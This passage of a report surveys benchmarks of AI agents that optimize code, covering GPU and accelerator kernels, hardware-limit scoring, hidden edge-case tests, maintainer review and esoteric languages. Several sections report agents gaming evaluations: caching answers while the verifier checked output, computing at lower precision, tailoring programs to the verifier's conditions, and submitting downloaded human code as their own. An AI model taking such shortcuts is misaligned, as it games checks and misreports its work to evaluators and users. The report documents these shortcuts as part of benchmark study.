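Delayed loading alone makes the program 1.01 times as fast, because the program ends up loading the libraries anyway. With the fast simulator in place, the program no longer needs those libraries, and delayed loading makes it 6.4 times as fast.

An agent that tries one change at a time and keeps only what helps, as *AutoKernel* does, could easily discard delayed loading, because a 1% gain is hard to tell from noise. Finding the combination requires understanding why the first attempt failed. Liu and colleagues estimate from a sample of 480 earlier runs that in about half, the speed or correctness of an optimization depended on the settings or on which part of the code ran. In one run, the agent optimized a routine that the program never called. It discovered this when the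 new compiled program was identical to the old one.

Timing noise is worst for the fastest programs, because they finish so quickly that small delays matter. One equation solver's speedup fell from 63× to 20× when the team reran it on other processors with new input data. The reward formula hides most of that difference, giving 0.98 for 63× and 0.95 for 20×. An agent therefore gains very little by turning an excellent program into an outstanding one, which is where an expert might stand out.

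### Longer runs and repeated runs

Eight hours may be too short to show what an agent can do. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 12 or 24 hours on each of 25 tasks from AI infrastructure, the software that trains and runs AI models. GPT-6 Astra led overall after a quarter of the time, but Claude Opus 5.5 had overtaken it by the halfway point. Opus finished first on 17 tasks and Astra on six.

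In 135 of the 150 runs, the agent improved its best score in the second half of the run. Many of these gains may have been tiny. In 51 runs, the agent set a new best after going at least a quarter of its budget without progress, but the improvement was larger than 1% in only 29 of those. The harness also helped the agents keep going by prompting them to continue whenever they tried to finish early.

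Opus 5.5 wrote a codec that went well beyond existing human work in compressing the data that a video model keeps in memory while it generates a clip. A codec published by human researchers shrank the data about 6.8-fold, while Opus's shrank it 20.9-fold on one set of videos and 18.8-fold on another, with better picture quality on both. The human codec groups similar data and then rounds off the remaining differences one value at a time. Opus's codec first transforms those differences to concentrate the information in fewer numbers, then gives common values shorter codes. Both techniques are old, but the researchers hadn't combined them this way. The gain was in memory, not speed, and Opus could study the human codec first.

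Agents often stop before they run out of improvements. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) had an agent write notes at the end of a session, then started a new session from the notes and the edited code. They did this eight times on two tasks, and the second session made the program faster every time, by a factor of 1.02 to 2.48.

The main experiment tested seven combinations of model and harness on 12 tasks, and no combination came first on more than four. The harness seemed to matter a lot. Claude Opus 4.7 made a text-processing program 23.5 times as fast in a harness called OpenCode, but only 1.04 times as fast in Claude Code. But on an image-processing task, Claude Code did more than twice as well as OpenCode.

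Each of those figures comes from a single run, so luck could explain some of the gap. In *HPCAgent-Bench*, Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent 20 times on one kernel and got speedups from 0.51× to 100×, because the agent chose different algorithms on different runs. Results varied much less on a kernel whose baseline already ran in parallel. They calculate that one run on each of 40 kernels can reliably detect a difference between two agents only if one agent's code is roughly 1.3 to 2 times as fast as the other's.

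HPCAgent-Bench has 722 kernels and stricter timing rules than most benchmarks. A speedup counts only if a statistical test supports it, and the verifier draws fresh random inputs from a secret source. Agents running on three freely available models wrote code up to five times as fast as the output of automatic parallelizers, programs that spread a computation over several processor cores. On a second machine, 93–99% of the solutions without device-specific code still gave correct answers, and the kernels with the largest speedups on the first machine tended to have the largest on the second. Automatic parallelizers are a useful baseline, but they are much easier to beat than a performance engineer.

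### Finding the slow part

In large systems, the hard part is often working out what to speed up. Many websites consist of dozens of small programs, or microservices, that call each other over a network, and a delay in one can come from a problem in another. For *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) wanted to test agents on such systems but could not find enough real examples. They searched more than 10,000 commits in 12 projects and found only 15 clean fixes for a performance problem.

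So they took seven working systems and slowed them down on purpose, for example by making services exchange many small messages where one would do. The resulting benchmark, MicroPerf-Bench, has 65 tasks. The score is the share of the added delay that the agent removes:

score = 100 × (slowed − agent's version) / (slowed − original)

If the changes raised the average response time from 80 to 120 milliseconds and the agent brings it down to 100, the score is 50.

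The best of nine combinations of model and harness scored an average of 42.0 over three runs of every task. In most failures, the code was correct and broke no rules, but the system was no faster because the agent had fixed something other than the bottleneck. The three human experts who checked the tasks identified the planted problem from the system's behavior in 81.5% of cases, but unlike the agents, they did not have to fix it.

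The gap may be smaller for stronger agents. The three models were GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and two of them were well behind the leading models on Accelerate Bench. The agents had two hours per task and weren't explicitly instructed to measure performance.

### Speedups from shortcuts

An agent can also raise its score without writing better code, for example by storing answers to reuse later or tailoring the program to the test data. Shetty and Jain (2025) found that up to 30% of one model's attempts on GSO used shortcuts that the correctness tests missed. The GSO leaderboard now includes a score adjusted for such shortcuts, which a detector looks for by comparing each patch with the engineer's patch and the test cases.

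Cui and colleagues became suspicious when a few agents reported speedups far larger than any they could confirm. One agent had studied how the verifier ran the program and rewritten the program to suit exactly those conditions. The researchers discarded such results and repeated the tasks with stricter rules. Shortcuts were most common with GPT-5.5, though the researchers inspected only some of the runs.

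Other teams have tried to stop shortcuts in advance. In Infrathon, a second AI model reviews every submission before the private tests. This reviewer rejected an early attempt at the video codec because Opus 5.5 had downloaded part of the human researchers' codec and submitted it as its own. For Accelerate Bench, Liu and colleagues wrote eight deliberately invalid programs for two of the tasks, and their verifier rejected all eight. Four of these programs had passed an older set of tests that checked only one component.

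It isn't always clear what counts as a shortcut. The equations in Accelerate Bench's solver task have a regular structure, and the agents got their enormous speedups by replacing a general method with one that works only for equations with that structure, which the rules allow. A laboratory that solves such equations every day would benefit from the speedup, but a laboratory with irregular equations couldn't use the new program.

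## Benchmarks on new and unusual hardware

When a new chip comes out, it has hardly any public code, some instructions have changed, and programs have to move data through memory differently. New chips are therefore a natural test of rare skill, because an agent can't rely on patterns it learned from older code. Agents can now write correct kernels for several unusual chips if they can compile and test their code. It is much less clear whether those kernels are as fast as an expert's, partly because few experts have written any for these chips.

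*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes Meta's system for generating kernels and illustrates how much work new hardware creates. Meta runs its advertising models on NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own MTIA chips. Writing and tuning a kernel for one of these platforms takes an expert two to eight weeks, and a new generation of hardware makes much of that work obsolete every 12 to 18 months. A missing kernel can be worse than a slow one. If a chip has no kernel for one step in preparing the data, that step has to run on a separate server. For one of Meta's models, the extra network traffic added 10 to 20 milliseconds to a request that had to finish in under 100.

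Like NVIDIA, Huawei has changed its chips' instructions from one generation to the next. On its Ascend 910 chips, each vector instruction reads its data from an on-chip buffer and writes the result back there. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *CANNBot-CAKE* that the newer Ascend 950 can also keep data in registers, which are small, fast stores inside the processor. To use them, the programmer has to mark which elements each instruction applies to. Some instructions also take raw memory addresses, with no check that they are in range.

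### Writing a kernel for an unfamiliar chip

Amazon's Trainium accelerator has separate engines for matrix operations, vector operations, control flow and general work. A kernel that multiplies two matrices on it takes roughly these steps:

1. Divide the matrices into tiles. Trainium's tiles have 128 rows, so a matrix with 1,000 rows needs eight of them, and the last tile has 24 empty rows that must not affect the result.
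2. Copy each tile from main memory into a 24-megabyte scratchpad on the chip. The program has to order every transfer itself.
3. Multiply the tiles on the matrix engine, adding up the partial products in another small memory.
4. Copy the finished tile back to main memory.
5. Compile the kernel, run it on random inputs and compare the output with PyTorch's.
6. Find out where the time goes, change the tile sizes or the order of the work, and test again.

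*NKI-Agent* (Tang, Huan and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent gets through the first five steps. The agent's first attempt used a multiplication command that doesn't exist on Trainium, and the compiler's error message included the right one. The second attempt used that command on tiles of the wrong shape. The third compiled but gave wrong answers because the agent hadn't added up the partial products properly, and the fourth was correct.

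A kernel for an Ascend chip needs a compatible second program, which runs on the host computer and decides how to divide the data among the chip's cores. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that spent 19 rounds speeding up a kernel called EngramGateFusion and cut its total running time on 20 test cases from 1,452 to 776 microseconds. For one of the gains, the agent found that starting a vector instruction took longer than processing the data, so it rewrote the kernel to use fewer instructions. But the kernel failed 12 of the 20 cases when the team first submitted it for official grading, because the grading machine had a closely related chip on which the host program and the kernel calculated different memory layouts. The agent fixed this in round 20.

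### Distance from the hardware limit

If no expert has tuned code for a new chip, the hardware's limit can serve as the target. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), which NVIDIA released in March 2026, uses this target for Blackwell GPUs. The team used a language model to extract 7,400 pieces of computation from the code of 124 AI models, then selected 235 as problems. Some use four-bit or eight-bit number formats, and the fastest solutions to many should depend on features new to Blackwell.

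The speed-of-light bound is the longer of two times:

bound = max(arithmetic operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / peak bytes per second)

The byte count includes only data that has to enter or leave the chip, on the assumption that a good kernel keeps intermediate results on the chip. One problem multiplies two matrices and adds a third, which requires moving about 126 megabytes. At the GPU's 8 terabytes per second, that takes about 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds, so the bound is 0.06 milliseconds, the larger of the two times.

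A real kernel may never reach the bound, for example because the GPU slows down to save power. A kernel might also legitimately beat it, because the calculation uses only the matrices' sizes and ignores shortcuts that their contents allow. NVIDIA's team checks any result below the bound for errors or cheating.

The score compares a kernel's time with the bound and a baseline:

score = 1 / (1 + (kernel time − bound) / (baseline time − bound))

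If the bound is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 1 / (1 + 25/50), or about 0.67. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1.

Lin and colleagues ran AI agents on all 235 problems, with ordinary PyTorch code as the baseline. The median score was 0.732, which corresponds to closing about 63% of the gap between PyTorch and the bound. The 33 problems with low-precision formats had a median of 0.757, so the newer formats don't seem to have lowered the agents' scores. The team doesn't name the model it used.

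A kernel can score 0.732 and still be far from the bound. In the example above, where the PyTorch code took 100 microseconds, that score corresponds to a time of 68 microseconds, or 73% of the speed the hardware allows. If the PyTorch code had taken 1,000 microseconds, the same score would correspond to 398 microseconds, or only 13% of the possible speed. Speedups are even less informative about the remaining gap. Across the benchmark, a kernel's speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation with its distance from the bound, and some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than ten times as long as the bound.

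The agents also cheated often enough to distort a benchmark without checks for cheating. The checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%. The most common trick was to calculate at lower precision than the problem required and convert the answer back at the end. In another, the kernel computed the answer once, while the verifier was checking its output, and then returned the stored answer during the timed runs.

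There is no human score to compare with the agents' 0.732. NVIDIA's kernel engineers measure their work as a percentage of the speed-of-light bound, so the company probably has figures for experts. Publishing those figures for the same problems would allow a direct comparison.

Twenty-six of the problems come from FlashInfer-Bench, which records operations and data sizes from software that runs language models for users. The agents' median on these was 0.789, the highest of the four groups. FlashInfer was also the basis for a contest at the MLSys 2026 conference. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* that agents wrote every line of one winning team's Blackwell kernels.

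### AMD chips and unseen shapes

AMD's GPUs are common in data centers, but far more public kernel code exists for NVIDIA's. *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of agent and model on 196 tasks using AMD's MI300X. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which were recent in May 2026 but have since been replaced. Each agent had an hour per task and attempted every task three times.

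Some tasks use HIP, AMD's counterpart to NVIDIA's CUDA language. Others use Triton, a higher-level language in which the compiler handles more details. After the agents finished, the team ran the agents' kernels on eight new sets of input sizes per task, including awkward ones such as the prime number 4,003. The last column shows how often the agent's kernel was correct on new sizes that the original code handled correctly.

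| Task | Number of tasks | Baseline | Best geometric mean speedup | Correct on new sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve a HIP kernel | 24 | Kernels drafted with AI and reviewed by people | 3.31× | 94–100% |
| Improve a Triton kernel | 148 | Existing kernels, mostly from the vLLM serving software | 1.31× | 91–99% |
| Write a HIP kernel from PyTorch code | 24 | The PyTorch code | 4.64× | 60–90% |

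Agents seldom broke an existing kernel. When they wrote one from scratch, they often hard-coded the sizes they had been shown, and the kernel failed on others. A verifier that uses only the visible sizes would miss this, much as tests on short lists missed Bloch's binary search bug. The best combination of agent and model on new sizes, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, still got about one in ten wrong.

The agents' speedups were largest over plain PyTorch and smallest over kernels from vLLM, a program for running language models. Younesian and colleagues attribute the small gains on Triton tasks to the Triton compiler, which already does much of the optimization. Better baselines probably also contributed, since companies use vLLM in production.

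### Correct kernels that run slowly

A kernel can also lose its speed advantage when it moves from one NVIDIA GPU to another. In *KernelBenchX*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five methods of generating Triton kernels on 176 tasks and timed the results on six NVIDIA GPUs. On the A100, 18% of the correct kernels were slower than ordinary PyTorch code, compared with 76% on the L20. None of the methods told the model which GPU it was writing for.

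These results come from fairly weak systems. Two of the methods were agents built on DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from late 2025, and another was a single attempt by an unspecified version of Claude. The best method, an agent called GEAK, wrote correct kernels for only 30.7% of tasks, while nearly all the combinations in AgentKernelArena exceeded 88% in every category. The tasks differ, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure progress, but newer models and fuller access to tools probably explain much of it.

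All five methods failed on 72% of the 60 fusion tasks, which combine several operations in one kernel so that intermediate results don't have to go back to main memory. In one of these, the kernel had to take the exponential of every number in a list and average the results. GEAK's kernel filled the unused slots in each block with zeros, which is normal before adding numbers up, but the exponential of zero is one. If a block has 1,024 slots and only 1,000 hold data, the total is too large by 24. Each line of the kernel follows a standard pattern, and the error comes from combining them.

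GEAK had three rounds to improve its kernels. The share of correct kernels rose from 18.2% to 30.7%, but their average speedup fell from 1.58× to 1.44×. The kernels that GEAK repaired in the first revision averaged only 1.16×, which lowered the average, so the drop doesn't mean that revision made good kernels slower. The agent can learn what to fix from an error message, but making a correct kernel faster may require a different design. Most of the 352 revisions that Wang and colleagues analyzed were small repairs or changed nothing important, and few were attempts to improve speed.

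### Chips with little public code

Models do much worse on their first attempts at code for rarer chips because they have fewer examples to learn from. Pan and colleagues cite earlier tests in which models wrote a correct CUDA kernel for NVIDIA GPUs in one attempt 44–53% of the time, but a correct Ascend kernel at most 2.1% of the time. One source for these figures is MultiKernelBench, a 2025 benchmark that covers NVIDIA GPUs, Ascend chips and Google's TPUs, so at least some of the models are more than a year old. *AgenticCANN* (2026) similarly reports that, without extra information about Ascend, standard models could produce code that compiled only for the simplest operations, which process each number separately.

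A newer model did little better on Trainium when it couldn't test its code. Tang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 one attempt at each of 150 tasks, and it solved 6%. When it could compile and check its kernels on a real chip, up to ten times per task, it solved 77.3%. On the hardest third of the tasks, which are whole components of AI models, its success rate rose from zero to 74%.

A much smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, solved 14% in one attempt and only 20% with the same tools. As with the strange programming languages, the stronger model gained far more from running its code. The Trainium result therefore supports the argument that checkable feedback can make up for scarce data. Tang and colleagues didn't measure how fast the kernels ran, so the result covers only correctness.

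The most direct comparison across chips is Meta's *KernelEvolve*, which reports correct kernels for 160 PyTorch operations on each of three hardware platforms. With enough testing and information, then, the gap in correctness between common and rare chips can disappear, at least for individual operations. Meta also reports speedups of up to 17× over PyTorch, but that maximum doesn't show how the typical kernel compares with one that an engineer spent weeks on.

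Huawei's results are more informative about speed. Pan and colleagues tested their system, CAKE, with 53 operations on the Ascend 950. Its kernels passed all 1,060 public test cases and 98.3% of 4,240 hidden ones, and were on average 1.33 times as fast as the baseline. These figures use the best result for each operation across several versions of the benchmark, so a single run might do worse.

*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) includes many edge cases in its tests. Ascend chips move data fastest when each row's length is a multiple of 512 bytes, so at least half of the public cases for each operation use other lengths. Some inputs contain infinities or not-a-number (NaN) values. The hidden cases follow the same rules. The 73 failures on these cases were spread over 15 of the 53 operations, so more than a quarter of the operations had a kernel with at least one known bug.

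The baseline is Huawei's own software, so this is closer to a test against professional engineers than a comparison with unoptimized code would be. But Gao and colleagues dropped some of the requirements for production kernels, such as support for certain data types and sizes, and a kernel with fewer requirements can be faster without being better engineered.

People also gave most of these systems a lot of help. Tang and colleagues wrote templates for different data layouts, which they credit with most of the improvement on hard tasks. Meta supplied KernelEvolve with information about its private chip. People at Huawei review the lessons CAKE records from earlier runs before the system treats them as reliable. *Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity* (2026), a November project on Trainium, used an agent to optimize a kernel within constraints based on experts' advice. According to *SLAI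 T-Rex* (2026), optimization on Ascend still depends heavily on experts' rules of thumb.

Some of this help is needed only once per chip. *AMDKernelVault* describes 62,153 HIP kernels that AMD generated and tested as training data, more than three times the number of examples that Tehrani and colleagues counted in the public GPU dataset. A chip becomes less unusual as its manufacturer publishes code for it, so forecasters should specify how long after a rare chip's release the test takes place.

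### When the baseline is weak

Large speedups on unusual chips, like those on Accelerate Bench, may mostly reflect how much room the existing software left for improvement. VibeServe, a system of AI agents that builds programs for running AI models, shows the problem clearly. One agent plans the work, another writes the code, and two more check its accuracy and speed. Kamahori, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VibeServe*, compared the resulting programs with existing software on common and uncommon tasks:

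| Task | Baseline | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on an NVIDIA H100 | vLLM, which engineers have tuned for years | None |
| Speech recognition on an NVIDIA L4 | A vLLM plugin without suitable caching | 1.69× |
| Writing structured data on a MacBook | Plain word-by-word generation | 2.6× |
| Answering questions about a long shared text | vLLM, rereading the text for every request | 3.45× |
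| Editing code when most of the output is predictable | vLLM without any prediction | 5.95× |
| Generating images on a MacBook | PyTorch | 6.27× |

On the mainstream task, the agents needed 60 rounds to match vLLM. All the large gains came on tasks where the baseline lacked a suitable feature. For code editing, the gain falls from 5.95× to 2.0× if vLLM uses a small second model to guess the next words, a standard technique.

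The agents also cut the same image model's response time on an H100 by 21%, a speedup of about 1.27×. On the MacBook they reached 3.5×, then raised that to 6.27× with an approximation that reused one part of the calculation for up to 16 steps. The speedup was presumably larger on the MacBook because the baseline there was weaker, not because the agents were more skilled.

Kamahori and colleagues tested directly how much the baseline matters. On four AMD accelerators, the agents' program handled 2.33 times as much work within the required response time as SGLang, another widely used serving program. The team had needed to adapt SGLang to run the model on these chips, and had tuned it only to some extent. They then let VibeServe optimize SGLang for 105 hours, the same time it had for its own program, which made SGLang about 1.7 times as fast and cut the advantage to 1.37×. A large part of the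 original gain therefore came from comparing a well-tuned program with a less well-tuned one.

Comparing a kernel with the hardware limit can also show that a baseline is weak. Huawei had no official kernel for EngramGateFusion, so the natural baseline was about a hundred small PyTorch operations that do the same job. The agent's kernel was on average 29.5 times as fast as those operations, but it took 12.6 times as long as the estimated hardware minimum. An expert might have come much closer to that minimum, or found that it was out of reach.

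The agents also relied heavily on expert work on common hardware, because VibeServe includes a library of techniques drawn from mature serving programs and published research. Without the library, the agents reached about 1,100 tokens (word fragments) per second on the mainstream task, compared with about 10,000 for the full system. They spent their time adjusting small settings and missed the larger redesigns that the library would have led them to. VibeServe is therefore stronger evidence that agents can apply known methods in new settings than that they can invent methods for a chip nobody understands yet.

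A kernel several times as fast as the default is valuable to a company with an unusual chip and no specialist, even if the default was weak. But matching expert engineers is a higher standard. Testing for that would require giving experts the same chip and documentation as the AI, and the two to eight weeks that Meta says such a kernel normally takes.

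## Tests of edge cases and unfamiliar problems

A program can be fast on the inputs its developers timed and still fail on a rare one. Average scores do little to reveal this. Suppose 1% of a program's inputs are rare, and an AI system's version handles 99.9% of the common inputs correctly but only 50% of the rare ones. Its overall success rate is

0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.994

or 99.4%. An expert's version that handles 99.9% of the common inputs and 99% of the rare ones scores 99.9%. The two scores differ by half a percentage point, although the AI's version fails 50 times as often on rare inputs. Over a million inputs, it fails about 6,000 times and the expert's version about 1,100 times.

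A good test has to include rare cases deliberately, because testing on random inputs doesn't help much. If a tester picks 100 inputs at random, the AI's version has a 55% chance of passing on all of them. If the tester picks ten of the rare inputs instead, that chance is about one in a thousand.

### Finding rare failures

One way to test agents on unfamiliar cases is to add hidden tests to the ones they can see, as AgentKernelArena did with new matrix sizes. In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to beat code published by human researchers. The agents could test their work on one set of workloads, and a verifier graded the final version on a set that included hidden ones. Most runs that beat the researchers' code on the overall score still fell short on at least one measure or workload.

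Hidden tests can also be too strict. Many coding benchmarks reuse tests from open-source projects, and OpenAI points out that developers write such tests to check one particular change. A different solution may be just as good and still fail them.

Another method is to generate the inputs with a program. The test then needs a way to detect wrong answers, such as a slow but trusted version of the code being tested, or a rule that every right answer obeys. In binary search, for example, the middle position must lie between the lowest and the highest. A generator that tries positions near the limit of Java's integers might produce 1.5 billion and 2 billion. Their sum wraps round to about −795 million, so the buggy formula gives a middle position of about −397 million, which breaks the rule. The test finds Bloch's bug without building a list of a billion entries.

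On Huawei's CANN Bench, awkward inputs exposed at least one bug in the kernels for 15 of the 53 operations, although the kernels passed 98.3% of the hidden cases.

Repeated runs help distinguish bad luck from consistent failure. Sharma and Chopra gave five models eight attempts, without tools, at each problem in EsoLang-Bench, their benchmark of unusual programming languages. On Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 solved 5.0% of the problems on a typical attempt and 8.8% in at least one of eight attempts. In Whitespace, where only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, no model solved any of the 80 problems in its 640 attempts. More attempts would not have helped there. Showing that a system is reliable takes many more trials than showing that it can succeed.

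### Review by maintainers

Some faults are found only when somebody reads the code. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The agent gets a project's code and a description of a problem, and has to write a patch. Epoch AI explains that the verifier then runs two sets of tests, one that failed on the old code and should now pass, and one that passed on the old code and should still pass. A patch can pass both sets and still contain a bug that neither covers.

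METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches for three of these projects. Most of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they did not know which patches people had written.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so they were either stricter than the original reviewers or inconsistent. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Across the five models, the adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark's own scores.

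Not all of these rejections involved edge cases. The maintainers could reject a patch for having bugs or not solving the problem, for breaking other code, or for being badly written. Better tests might have caught the bugs and breakages, but not the badly written code. The main improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was that many patches that would have failed the tests now had only quality problems.

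The result shows that test scores overstated how useful the agents of 2025 were. It is weaker evidence about the agents' limits, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The tasks were mostly small fixes, since the average human patch changed only about 17 lines.

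METR's study provides good evidence of a gap between AI patches' test scores and maintainers' acceptance of them, but hardly any evidence of a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended work. Acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores did, but when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

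### Unfamiliar languages

An agent may fail on an unfamiliar problem because the problem is new or because it is hard. To isolate the effect of novelty, a test should keep the difficulty the same and change only how familiar the problem is.

EsoLang-Bench tests models on unfamiliar code by setting the same 80 problems in Python and in esoteric programming languages. The problems are split into four difficulty levels of 20, ranging from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list, and a program must pass all six tests for its problem. Models that solved every problem in Python solved none above the easiest level in the esoteric languages when given only the documentation. Adding three worked examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

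The kind of error depended on the language. In Whitespace, Shakespeare and Unlambda, 70–100% of GPT-5.4's programs were invalid. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its programs were valid, but many gave wrong answers.

These are the percentages of problems that agents solved when Sharma and colleagues let them run their code, with the number of public repositories for each language in brackets:

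| Agent | Whitespace (125) | Shakespeare (11) | Befunge-98 (86) | Brainfuck (2,028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

Brainfuck has by far the most public code of the four languages, but five of the six agents did worst on it or tied for worst. All six did best on Whitespace, where models without tools had scored zero. An interpreter reports invalid code immediately, which probably explains much of the improvement. Once agents can run their code, how awkward a language is seems to matter more than how rare it is.

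On one Brainfuck problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed. Brainfuck is awkward to write by hand because it has no variable names, so the programmer has to remember what each memory cell holds. The Python program kept track of that automatically. When Sharma and colleagues banned such generators, Opus solved 27 of the 80 problems instead of 64.

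EsoLang-Bench controls well for the difficulty of the problem but not for the difficulty of the language. A human expert would also struggle to write long Brainfuck programs by hand, and would probably also write a program to generate them. Gleam and MoonBit, the new languages that Giagnorio and colleagues tested, are a better choice because they are designed for ordinary use, but the models in that study were old.

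The setup also affects results. In an early test on the EsoLang-Bench website, OpenAI's coding agent Codex solved only 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems with access to an interpreter. GPT-5.4 later solved nearly all of them, also in Codex. Now that one agent has almost reached the maximum score, EsoLang-Bench is mainly useful for comparing weaker agents. It separates those much better than SWE-bench Verified, where the same six agents all scored between 73% and 80%.

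These tests compare each model with its own score in Python, so they can't show whether a human programmer would learn the languages faster. Anthropic's puzzles for an imaginary machine do include a comparison with humans.

### Problems newer than the training data

A model can't have memorized a problem that appeared after its developers collected the training data. LiveCodeBench therefore records the release date of each of its programming contest problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) does the same with harder problems, and olympiad medalists judged the models' performance. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which describes an NVIDIA model, reports that LiveCodeBench Pro adds new problems daily, mainly from top contests. The model was tested on 166 problems from early 2025 and 167 from the following months.

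Such problems soon stop being new. Version 6 of LiveCodeBench, as used in those tests, covers problems from August 2024 to May 2025. Sharma and colleagues list version 6 scores of 84.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 84.1% for GPT-5.4 and 83.9% for Kimi K2.5. All three models came out in 2026, so their training data may well include the problems and published solutions. Kimi K2.5 almost matched the other two here but averaged only 11.3% across the four strange languages, so its LiveCodeBench score would have been a poor guide to how well it handles unfamiliar code.

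To check for memorization, testers can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. The newer problems may be harder, however, so the comparison needs a second model whose training ended before either set appeared. Suppose model A solves 80% of the older problems and 60% of the newer ones, while model B, which can't have seen any of them, solves 50% and 45%. B's score falls by five points because the newer problems are harder. A's score falls by 20 points, and the extra 15-point drop suggests that A had seen the older problems. This estimate is rough, because a harder set may not lower both models' scores equally.

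Contests also make it possible to compare models with people. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students, gives gold medals to about the top twelfth of contestants, and the ICPC World Finals, for university teams, gives them to the top four teams. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) compared models with the medal thresholds of past contests. The best models of mid-2025 reached silver-medal level on IOI problems and gold-medal level on World Finals problems. But the models could have seen these old problems in training, so the results are weak evidence of how well they solve novel ones. Live contests avoid this weakness because their problems are new.

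New contest problems seldom require new ideas. Their setters already know a solution and expect strong contestants to find one within a few hours by combining techniques they have learned. Testing a model on new problems is a good way to rule out memorized answers, but it doesn't show whether the model can solve a problem when nobody knows which techniques will work.

### Problems with no known best answer

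Other benchmarks use problems where the best answer is unknown but a program can score any valid attempt. *FrontierCS* (2025) has 156 of these, each with a reference solution from an expert. In one, the task is to pack irregular shapes into as little space as possible. Any arrangement without overlaps is valid, and denser ones score higher. Neither the experts nor the models found the best arrangement. *ALE-Bench* (2025) takes similar problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. The original contests lasted between four hours and 15 days.

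Mang and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that agents were still below the top human experts on both benchmarks. But an agent usually writes one program for each task and gets a score at the end, whereas an engineer can measure each change and try again. FrontierCS 2, the benchmark by Mang and colleagues, is closer to an engineer's work.

FrontierCS 2 has 48 tasks in 13 areas, including databases, security and robotics. It builds nearly every task from the code that accompanied a research paper, deleting the part that contained the paper's main contribution and measuring how well the original performed. The agent has five hours to write a replacement. It can submit patches at any time and get a score on a development set, but it has no internet access, so it can't download the original.

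To pass, the replacement must meet a threshold on every measure and every hidden workload. In one task, which involves software that generates video, the agent's version must take at most 0.96 times as long as the researchers' version, and three measures of picture quality must stay within narrow margins of the original's.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of the tasks, and each of the other 11 agents passed fewer than half. On 16 tasks, every agent failed. These results come from one run per task. The ranking also depended on the budget for each run, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did best when that budget was very small.

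Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 produced the most original solution, for a system that lets someone look up a database entry without the server learning which one. In the researchers' version, the server sends a value for each group of entries with every reply. The user needs only one of these values, but asking for it would reveal an earlier lookup. Muse Wonder replaced all the values with two checksums. Some disk arrays use the same technique to recover data when two disks fail.

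The technique works because the user already has a copy of the values and knows which two might be out of date. Suppose these are the values for groups 2 and 5, and call the errors in them a and b. The server sends the sum of all its values, and another sum in which it first multiplies each value by its group number. The user calculates the same two sums from the old copy and subtracts them. If the differences are 7 and 23, then

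a + b = 7
2a + 5b = 23

so a is 4 and b is 3, and the user can correct both values. The real system uses a different kind of arithmetic, but the principle is the same. Two numbers do the work of a long list, so every reply is shorter.

Most agents passed this task, but none of the others shortened the messages nearly as much as Muse Wonder. GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher despite a much smaller saving, and Mang and colleagues noticed Muse Wonder's idea only when they read the code. A benchmark can therefore measure how good a solution is without showing whether it contains a new idea.

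FrontierCS 2 also gives agents a lot of help. The remaining code still calls the deleted functions, so the agent knows where its work must fit and what it must produce, whereas the researchers had to find the problem themselves. Their papers are public, so a model may have read some of them in training, even if the agent can't look them up during the test. When all the agents fail a task, they may have lacked a necessary idea, or the task may have required too much engineering to finish in five hours.

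Even so, an agent that improves on published research code for more than half of a varied set of tasks is doing a large part of an expert engineer's job. These results suggest that the best agents can often match experts at improving a specific part of a working system, but they provide much less evidence about whether they can invent such a system.

### Open problems solved in late 2026

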